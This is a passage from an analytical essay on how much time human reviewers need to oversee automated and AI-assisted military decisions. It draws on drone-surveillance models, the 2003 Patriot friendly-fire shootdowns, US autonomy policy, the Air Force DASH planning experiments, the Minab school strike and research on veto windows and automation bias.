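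That second look can be very valuable. Suppose 10% of objects have the feature, and the operator reports it for 80% of the objects that have it and 20% of those that do not. After one "yes", the chance that the feature is present is only 31%. A second, independent "yes" raises it to 64%, and a "no" returns it to 10%. After an initial "no", the chance is below 3%, so a second look will seldom change what anyone does. If fuel allows only a few second looks, and the main worry is acting on a false alarm, the drone should save them for objects that the operator has flagged.

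Baker and colleagues compared three ways of valuing a second look with a rule based only on the operator's delay, running 100 simulations of each. The delay-only rule scored 0.60 on average. A method based on information theory scored 2.58, one with hand-picked values for each outcome scored 1.28, and the third scored 0.68, which is too close to 0.60 to count as an improvement. After the researchers adjusted the scores to balance real and harmless objects, the method with hand-picked values scored highest, and all three beat the delay-only rule.

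The scoring is little help in assessing false alarms, however. A drone earned a point for a second look at a real target if the operator's two answers differed, whichever came first, and for a second look at a harmless object if both answers were "no". There was no penalty if the operator called a harmless object dangerous twice. The results support using more than the operator's delay to decide on a second look, but they do not support any particular balance between missed threats and false alarms.

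Independence between the two looks matters here too, because a shadow that looks like a weapon may look the same on the second pass. *Optimal Human-Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* describes a controller that decides whether to take a second look, and from what height and angle, to reduce both false alarms and missed detections. The operator does the recognising. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming for Uncertainty Handling in UAV Operations* (Girard, Dharba and colleagues, 2007), from the same group, applies similar mathematics to an opponent who may be acting against the drone.

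All of these policies need an estimate of the operator's speed and accuracy. Speed is easy to measure, because a control room can record when an image arrives, when someone opens it and when they decide. Accuracy is harder to measure, because nobody may ever find out whether a dismissed object was dangerous. Baker and colleagues suggest calibrating the system with mock targets, and note that each operator may need a separate calibration. Staged events would also show when each event began, which ordinary records leave out.

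### Privacy and people wrongly flagged

The expected cost of ignorance includes only losses to the person who ordered the surveillance. More observation can never raise this cost, so the ideal by this measure would be to watch every site all the time. Freed and colleagues list noise from flights near homes among the side effects that a surveillance system must deal with, but the formula has no term for noise or for the privacy of the people being filmed.

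A planner could add one. Suppose events occur at a rate *λ* per minute, each minute of delay costs *c*, and each visit does privacy harm worth *k*. The cost per minute is then *λcT*/2 + *k*/*T*, which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k*/(*λc*))

With one event per 1,000 minutes on average, a delay cost of 1 per minute and a privacy cost of 0.05 per visit, the best interval between visits is ten minutes. If the privacy cost were four times as high, the best interval would double. Review time does not affect the best interval because in this example it adds the same cost at every interval.

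Choosing *k* is difficult. The people in the images usually have no say in it, and the harm may not be proportional to the number of visits. One recording kept for years could do more harm than 100 images that the operator deletes after a few seconds. Some people may also be harmed much more than others, because the schedule concentrates visits on sites where events seem most likely. If planners estimate that likelihood from past detections, the sites they watch most will produce more detections and attract still more visits.

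False alarms harm people more directly. The queue model includes the minutes an analyst spends on a false alarm, but not what happens to the person in the picture if the analyst believes it. Guards or police may stop, search or arrest that person, and the military may kill that person if it is using surveillance to choose targets.

Leaving out this harm makes human review look worse than it is. The earlier software gives about 100 false alerts for each real one. If guards would otherwise stop someone after every alert, a reviewer who takes five minutes and dismisses 90% of the false alerts prevents about 90 wrongful stops for each real event. The expected cost of ignorance would include only the five-minute delay. If each minute of delay does harm *c*, and the reviewer never dismisses the real alert, the review is worthwhile when wrongly stopping one person does more harm than *c*/18, the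 harm from about three seconds of delay.

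## Time limits in air defence and targeting

In air defence, the attacker determines how much time the defenders have. If a missile will arrive in 30 seconds, the defenders have less than 30 seconds for everything they do, including any decision a person makes. By contrast, a planner who uses drones to watch a site can choose how often to check it and how long an analyst spends on each image.

Suppose a radar detects a missile at range *R*, closing at speed *v*. It arrives after *R*/*v*, so a missile 30 kilometres away that covers one kilometre a second arrives in 30 seconds. The defenders have to destroy it while it is still some distance *r* away, and their interceptor, flying at an average speed *w*, takes *r*/*w* to get there. The time left for a decision is

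*B* = (*R* − *r*)/*v* − *r*/*w*

If the crew must stop the missile at least five kilometres away, and the interceptor also averages one kilometre a second, they have 25 − 5 = 20 seconds. If the radar needs five seconds to establish a track, they have 15.

Keeping time for a second shot uses up most of this time. In the same example, the second interceptor must launch no later than 20 seconds after detection. If the crew need three seconds to see that the first interceptor missed, it has to reach the missile at 17 seconds, when the missile is 13 kilometres away. The first interceptor takes 13 seconds to fly that far, so it must launch four seconds after detection, before the radar has finished establishing the track.

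Detecting the missile at 60 kilometres instead of 30 raises the decision time from 20 seconds to 50. A longer-range radar, or a warning from another unit, can therefore give an operator much more time than a better display can.

Slower or more distant threats also leave more time. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. Some planned systems would allow far less time. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that he hoped a space-based interceptor could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases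 decoys. Detecting the launch, any human decision and the interceptor's flight would all have to fit within those 90 seconds.

A strike on a mobile ground target must land before the target moves, which limits the time people have to approve it. If a rocket launcher stops for ten minutes and a drone finds it after two, eight minutes remain. An aircraft 100 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, needs six minutes and 40 seconds to reach the launcher. That leaves 80 seconds to identify it, look for civilians and approve the strike. If an armed drone is already overhead and its missile takes 30 seconds to land, people have seven and a half minutes.

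A building will usually still be there the next day, so the time limit for reviewing a strike on it often depends on how many targets commanders want to hit rather than on urgency. Commanders may still have good reason to hurry, for instance if crews there are about to launch missiles. If *n* reviewers are on duty for *H* hours and the commander wants to strike *N* targets, each target gets *nH*/*N* hours of one reviewer's time. With twenty reviewers on duty at all times, each target would get about 29 minutes if there were 1,000 targets in a day, and about seven minutes if there were 4,000.

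### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot can fire at aircraft and incoming missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two operating modes. Semi-automatic mode is management by consent, and automatic mode is management by exception, in which the operator has only a veto. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

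The contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Scud missiles because a person could not control each step of such an engagement in time. Hawley thinks the Army trusted the mode too much after that war.

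The two shootdowns mentioned earlier happened in March and April 2003. Mitchell and colleagues' report wrongly dates the war to 2004. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification request and got no reply.

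The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land.

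The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats and were poorly prepared to recognise false alarms.

The misclassification also made the decision seem urgent. FlightGlobal puts the range at 25 kilometres, which an anti-radiation missile flying at 800 metres a second would cover in about half a minute, so a crew that waited would be risking their lives. The aircraft was in fact on its way home and the crew had no deadline, but they could not know that without more information.

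A minute is four times the 15 seconds that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues gave for the Patriot veto, but the two figures may measure different things. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests consent, whereas Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. So it is unclear whether the Tornado shootdown was strictly a failed veto. On either account, a person had time to stop the engagement but saw no evidence on the screen that it was wrong.

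*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command traced the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes, along with the transponder, the computer's criteria, the training and the airspace procedures.

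After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave them another chance to check a target. In effect, the system once more needed a person's consent to fire, instead of firing unless someone vetoed it.

The safeguard failed on 2 April, when two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The second report gave them little reason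 for more confidence if both reports had the same cause. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars, which could mislead two batteries at once.

In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the Post's article, the command centre ordered the launch outright. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's statement that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better.

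If Hawley is right, the officer approved the attack without knowing it, because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board later recommended reprimanding him because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the evidence was much clearer afterwards than at the time. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

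The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record over the whole war. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Meanwhile, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles.

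Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, shot down friendly aircraft, although this was only about one shootdown for every 20,000 of those sorties. An operator who knew only that the system was about to fire should therefore have thought the target quite likely to be friendly. With so few engagements, the true share could be much higher or lower, but it was certainly not negligible.

The crews' training makes more sense given what they feared. According to the MIT slides, a missile that got through could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile is above 0.2%. If the missile would kill only ten, the threshold rises to about 17%. The figure of 1,000 deaths suits a chemical warhead aimed at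 a city or a camp. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the people around the radar, so the crew facing the Tornado needed much better evidence before firing than a crew facing a possible chemical attack.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and more sharing of information between systems. It considered the largely automatic design suitable for heavy missile attacks, which Iraq lacked the means to launch. An Army briefing in 2003 had gone further, recommending that crews operate Patriot manually and make every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In air defence, that phrase usually means a battery cut off from its headquarters, whatever its level of automation, and the British inquiry used it this way. A battery in which a person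 approves every shot can still be autonomous in this sense, and it lacks the information that would make the approval useful.

### What the rules require

US policy makes special provision for weapons that have to react this fast. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon whose operator can veto its attacks meets this definition, and the directive calls it operator-supervised.

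The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. It exempts operator-supervised systems that protect bases, vehicles and ships from attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems select only materiel as targets. The exemption covers what Patriot crews understood their system to be doing in 2003, which was shooting at missiles. The safety of such an exemption depends on how reliably the system recognises missiles.

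An autonomous weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Operators must have clear information about the system's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. A clear reminder that the batteries were in automatic mode might have stopped the officer in 2003 from ordering the launchers to ready.

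Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US military, finds that existing guidance covers how to develop autonomous weapons but leaves a gap on how to use them, and proposes rules to fill it. At the May 2026 hearing, Joni Ernst, who chairs a Senate armed services subcommittee, said the Pentagon was asking to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, and asked whether the rules were keeping pace. Michael answered that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran, and that he expected such policies to change more often.

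Under the Pentagon's AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, moving too slowly counts as a greater risk than deploying imperfect systems. The strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It did not replace the directive, so a programme can be under pressure to field a tool quickly and still have to show that people can exercise judgement over it.

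Some campaigners want Congress to set a minimum delay. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a five-second delay, which commanders could waive, before lethal decisions about people or vehicles. The proposal excludes systems that intercept incoming fire. Five seconds would be a quarter of the 20 seconds the crew has in the missile example. It would hardly hinder a planned strike, but would leave time for very little checking. The group's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that autonomy has real military value, for example when communications are down, but points out that the same conditions make a human safeguard hardest to provide. In June, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported on another proposal, a Senate amendment from Mark Kelly that would put legal limits on the use of AI in lethal force.

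International rules are less developed. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2023, a group of government experts has had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group was to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force, and any new protocol would bind only the countries that chose to join it.

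### Faster planning in the DASH experiments

Before anyone approves an attack, someone has to work out what to attack and what to use. In 2025 the US Air Force tested whether AI could speed up this work in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, software teams had a short time to build a tool for one part of battle management, and the Air Force then compared people working with and without machine help.

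| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI tools | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield | Baseline | Average decision time seven times shorter | Machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2 | Choose the best available weapon for a known target | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy "on par", but some plans would not work |
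| DASH 3 | Produce full courses of action across air, sea, space and cyberspace | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under 1 minute, 97% viable for the best tool | No invented facts observed |

In the first experiment, battle managers ran a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the software also responded to more than twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. Because everyone worked without the software first, practice may explain some of the improvement, but probably not a sevenfold one.

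Two accounts of the second experiment describe the software's accuracy differently. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that a single adjustment would have raised one algorithm's valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude stressed that not all the machine's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if people made about as many mistakes, but subtle errors in a machine's plan still take time and expertise to find.

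Claude's figures imply that the AI wrote plans 400 times faster than people, taking 0.8 seconds for each instead of 320. If a planner then spends a minute checking each of the AI's ten plans, the process takes just over ten minutes, compared with 16 for people to write three. Checking only the three most promising plans would cut it to about three minutes. The gain could be large, but it depends much more on how long the checks take than on whether the software needs eight seconds or one.

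Producing more options can make the decision slower. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem. That is too long to be practical, so the software has to rank the options, and a person who looks only at the top few is relying on the ranking as well as the plans.

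For the third experiment, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 48% of the human plans and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The human figure appears to cover the participants as a group, and the article does not give results for the other tools or for the best human team. One officer who took part described some of the machine's output as "80% solutions" that made a good starting point.

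Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, described further limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents but tended to forget them under pressure. The company with the best tool had translated all the documents and cleaned up every spreadsheet in advance. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

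Ohlund also said that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 took three hours, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one would shorten the process by a tenth. A further experiment in May 2026 therefore linked three steps, using tools from different companies. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one battle manager recalled that a single tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could do five or six. The analysis was still under way, and Ohlund reported only early trends.

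Linking steps saves more time but can also compound mistakes. If three tools make independent mistakes and none corrects another's, the final result is right only 73% of the time when each tool is right 90% of the time, and 91% of the time when each is right 97% of the time. A person who checks each step's output could stop an early mistake, but this would mean three waits instead of one.

All these figures come from the Air Force. The office developing the battle management system led the 2025 experiments, the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators in DASH 2, and a military public affairs officer wrote the official accounts. Those accounts give no participant numbers for the comparisons and no measure of how much results varied. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a further round in September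 2026 but gives no speeds or error rates. The experiments are good evidence that software can draft plans much faster than people, but weaker evidence that it drafts better ones. They do not show how much anyone could safely shorten the time for the final decision.

### An opponent who does not wait

The main military argument for removing human approval is that an opponent may not require it. At a conference in February 2026, retired general Kimberly Crider described a shift from competing on platforms to competing on the speed of decisions (transcript in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, 2026). If two sides see each other at the same moment and the first to fire usually wins, a side that waits 20 seconds for approval will lose most encounters with a side that doesn't.

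This argument is strongest in a duel between similar forces. A side that detects its opponent earlier has more time for human review. If a drone is approaching at 50 metres a second, detecting it one kilometre further out gives 20 more seconds for review. For a missile travelling at one kilometre a second, the same 20 seconds would require an extra 20 kilometres of detection range, which may be impossible. The argument is much weaker when the target is a building, because it stays in place however fast the opponent acts. Speed can still matter over days, because an opponent who strikes more buildings each day may gain an advantage.

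The surroundings matter as well as the time available. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that weapons that choose their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. In 2009, while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, he authorised an attack that wounded two Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all indicated that the enemy was there. He thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, but that a person should still decide. His case shows that a person can make the wrong decision with good information, so it supports the use of better information more clearly than human judgement.

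The 2003 shootdowns also complicate his distinction. The sky over Iraq and Kuwait was the kind of structured environment he considers suitable for machines, but it was full of friendly aircraft.

Human rights groups reject the idea that an opponent's choices should decide whether a country requires human approval. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch replies that the United States can influence international norms, and cites the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Such treaties can make a weapon less acceptable even to countries that have not joined them. But a rule on human approval would be harder to verify, because inspectors can find mines, while an opponent could remove an approval step from its software without anyone noticing. Each side would then have a reason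 to suspect the other of cheating.

Critics doubt that an approval step ensures human control. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, including people from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports. A click on an approval button shows that someone agreed, but not whether that person had the time, information and authority to refuse. The 2003 order to ready the launchers was an approval of this kind.

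Deveraux takes nearly the opposite view, that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. On this view, a weapon could be under human control without an approval button. The Tornado case gives this view some support, since an engineer who had narrowed the computer's criteria to Iraq's known missiles might have prevented the attack without making the crew's decision take any longer. But decisions made in advance keep a weapon under control only if nothing important changes before the attack.

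### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) says that at least 175 people died, most of them children, though other reports give lower totals. President Trump suggested that Iran might be responsible, but a US military investigation preliminarily found that the missile was American.

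According to The New York Times (2026), which interviewed people briefed on the investigation, US forces were attacking an Iranian base next to the school, and the school building had once been part of that base. Officers at US Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post's (2026) own sources said the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

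Old data is therefore the best-supported explanation, although the evidence for it comes from unnamed people describing unfinished work. Reuters (2026) confirmed with two sources that out-of-date intelligence was used, but added that it was unclear how this had happened or what else had contributed.

In July, CNN's sources said that senior officers had received messages warning that intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Pearls and Irritations, *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*, 2026). According to the sources, bypassing these warnings contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by then. If the account is right, someone could have caught the error before the attack by checking the intelligence,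 but chose not to.

That is consistent with haste but does not prove it. Officers might have skipped the check because they were short of time or thought the risk was low, or because nobody was clearly responsible for doing it. The target imposed no deadline, since a school does not move and the United States and Israel chose when to start the campaign. Any shortage of time would have come from the date of the attack and the number of targets.

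The case for blaming AI rests mostly on what the military's software can do. Small Wars Journal describes Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and helps choose targets, and cites a report in The New Yorker that a user needs only four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it. It also quotes Baker, writing in The Guardian, who blamed some people for failing to update a database and others for building "a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". This argument is about speed, and it could be correct even if the software worked exactly as intended. But there is no reported finding that AI selected the school or produced the wrong coordinates, and officers working by hand from the same data could have made the same mistake.

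To decide between these explanations, investigators would need to know who or what put the school on the target list and when, how long each reviewer spent on it, and what happened to the warnings. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions about the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting and its protections for civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already concluded in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. That conclusion does not depend on whether AI was involved.

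A check would have taken little of the time available. If 1% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year, a list of 1,000 that nobody has checked for five years contains about 49 that have changed. Rechecking them all at half an hour each would take 500 hours of work, or ten hours for 50 analysts. A commander planning a campaign over weeks could accept that delay far more easily than a Patriot crew could accept one of ten seconds.

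Extra time would also have helped only if it brought in new information. The Patriot crew would probably have got this by waiting, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change. A reviewer who spent an hour on the old Minab file would still have seen part of a military base, but five minutes with a recent satellite image might have revealed a school.

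## What human review catches, and how much time it needs

Giving a reviewer more time is worth the delay only if the reviewer then stops more mistakes. Two figures describe how well a review works. The catch rate is the share of a machine's wrong proposals that the reviewer stops, and the false-veto rate is the share of its correct proposals that the reviewer stops.

The catch rate and the false-veto rate mean little without each other. A reviewer who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%, but the machine never does anything. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are wrong. A reviewer who decides by coin toss stops about five of the wrong ones and 495 of the right ones. A good reviewer might stop eight wrong ones and 20 right ones, a catch rate of 80% and a false-veto rate of 2%. Even then, 20 of the 28 vetoes are mistakes, because wrong proposals are rare.

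### Speed and accuracy

People who have to decide faster usually make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. In the first few seconds of a review, the catch rate is close to zero because the reviewer is still reading the proposal. It then rises quickly as the reviewer spots the obvious mistakes. Eventually it levels off, because some mistakes do not show up in anything the reviewer can see. A simple formula with this shape is

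*k*(*t*) = *K* × (1 − e^(−(*t* − *t*₀)/*τ*)) for *t* > *t*₀, and zero before that

Here *k*(*t*) is the catch rate after *t* seconds of review, *t*₀ is the time needed to read the proposal, and *K* is the highest catch rate the reviewer can reach. The larger *τ* is, the more slowly the catch rate approaches *K*. If reading takes five seconds, *K* is 90% and *τ* is ten seconds, the formula gives these values.

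| Review time | Catch rate | Catch rate per second of review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0% | 0 |
| 7 s | 16% | 2.3 points |
| 10 s | 35% | 3.5 points |
| 14 s | 53% | 3.8 points |
| 20 s | 70% | 3.5 points |
| 30 s | 83% | 2.8 points |
| 60 s | 90% | 1.5 points |

In this example, a five-second review stops no wrong actions, so dropping it would end the delay to every right action without letting more wrong ones through. Extending the review to 20 seconds raises the catch rate by 70 percentage points, but another 40 seconds adds only 20 points.

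A reviewer who is short of time may catch more errors by checking some proposals properly than by glancing at all of them. With seven seconds for each proposal, the reviewer catches 16% of the errors. If the reviewer instead spends 14 seconds on each of a random half and skips the rest, they catch 27% of all errors.

Review time also affects the false-veto rate. A reviewer with little evidence can refuse whenever in doubt, which catches more errors but also stops more correct proposals, or approve whenever in doubt, which does the reverse. With more time, the reviewer can catch more errors without stopping more correct proposals. A tight deadline can therefore cause missed errors, needless refusals or both, and counting only one of these may make haste look harmless.

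The numbers in the table are invented. To find the real curve for a task, researchers would have to vary the review time and count both kinds of mistake. The best-known experiments on drone supervision did only part of this.

### The veto-window experiments

Heath Ruff and colleagues ran several of these experiments with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The results of their 2002 study favoured management by consent. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this approach also gave operators the best situation awareness, though operators did not always rate their workload as lower. Under manual control, performance fell sharply as the number of drones rose.

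Ruff and colleagues compared consent with exception in two further experiments, reported in a paper in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004). The drones photographed targets, and software drew red boxes around anything it classified as hostile. The operator checked that the boxes were on real targets, added or deleted boxes if necessary, and accepted or rejected the image. The software also proposed new routes for the operator to check. For half of the participants, the software was correct on 98% of images and all routes. For the rest, it was correct on 75% of each.

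| | Initial experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 16 |
| Drones | 2 or 4 | 4 |
| Veto window for images | 40 s | 15 s or 40 s |
| Veto window for routes | 15 s | 10 s or 15 s |
| Average time to deal with an image | 12 s | 11.7 s |
| Images left to the software | About 1% | 12.4% with the short window, 1% with the long one |

In the first experiment, the veto window for images was more than three times as long as the average review, so operators nearly always answered before it expired. The researchers therefore called their comparison of the two modes questionable, and they shortened the windows in the follow-up.

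With the shorter windows, operators still dealt with most proposals themselves. Under management by exception, they went through images faster when the window was short, and rated both the difficulty of the work and their workload higher. They also reported less confidence with short windows. The researchers suggest that operators hurried because the system would carry out any mistake they didn't correct in time. Management by exception seemed to add to their work here, although it is meant to reduce it.

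Mitchell and colleagues mention worse performance with shorter windows in their summary, but the original paper doesn't report any loss of accuracy. It reports effects on speed, workload, difficulty, confidence and how often the software acted alone. In the follow-up, operators got fewer images right when the software was less reliable, but the paper reports no such effect for window length. The experiment therefore shows that short windows put operators under pressure, but not that they made reviews worse. With only 16 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

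The paper also does not report what share of the software's mistakes people caught. Its figures do allow a rough estimate of how many errors the software made when nobody answered. Four drones sent 66 images per 16-minute session in the initial experiment. If the follow-up used the same number, the short window left about eight images per session to the software. It would have gotten about two of those wrong at 75% reliability, or about one every six sessions at 98%.

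Ruff and colleagues concluded that operators answered before the window closed because they preferred not to rely on the software. A heavy workload may be another reason. At the average times in the follow-up, 66 images and 16 route proposals would take about 890 of the 960 seconds in a session, not counting other tasks. If those averages reflect time spent working, an operator who spent the full 40 seconds on one image would fall behind on the next ones, so a longer window would do little to improve the review.

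Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, used the same simulator to measure how workload affects speed. Twenty-four US Air Force Academy cadets supervised three drones in one eight-minute trial and five in another.

| Measure | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to accept or reject a new route | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Average time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
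| Enemy targets correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Warning-light tasks completed correctly | 91% | 71% |

The cadets identified enemy targets equally well with three drones and with five, but took longer over other decisions with five. The biggest loss was on the warning lights, which had a ten-second limit and a lower priority. A study that measured only target identification would have found no harm from adding the two drones. The slower route decisions also show how a heavier workload leaves less time to spare in a fixed veto window. With a ten-second window, the average cadet would have had 3.9 seconds to spare with three drones and 2.3 seconds with five, and the slowest decisions would have run out of time first.

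### Automation bias

Extra time does not help a reviewer who has already decided to trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, or an error of omission, in which the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. The catch rate covers only errors of commission. If an air-defence system fails to recognise a missile, for example, it makes no proposal for a reviewer to veto.

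The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. This raises the false-veto rate, whereas automation bias lowers the catch rate. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

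Studies disagree about how a time limit affects automation bias. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people relied more on automation when they were short of time, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they relied on it less. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the question with 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate in front of them. Both times, they had a time limit for half of the images.

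The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm the time limit did when they worked alone. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI followed its wrong advice. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also relied on the AI more when they had less time.

The researchers also examined how far the AI's number pulled the experts' answers towards it. A common measure of this is the weight of advice:

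weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. If 40% was correct, the expert has let half of the AI's error through. A catch rate that counts each proposal as either stopped or accepted would not record this partial error. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and that the influence of the AI's estimate grew under the time limit.

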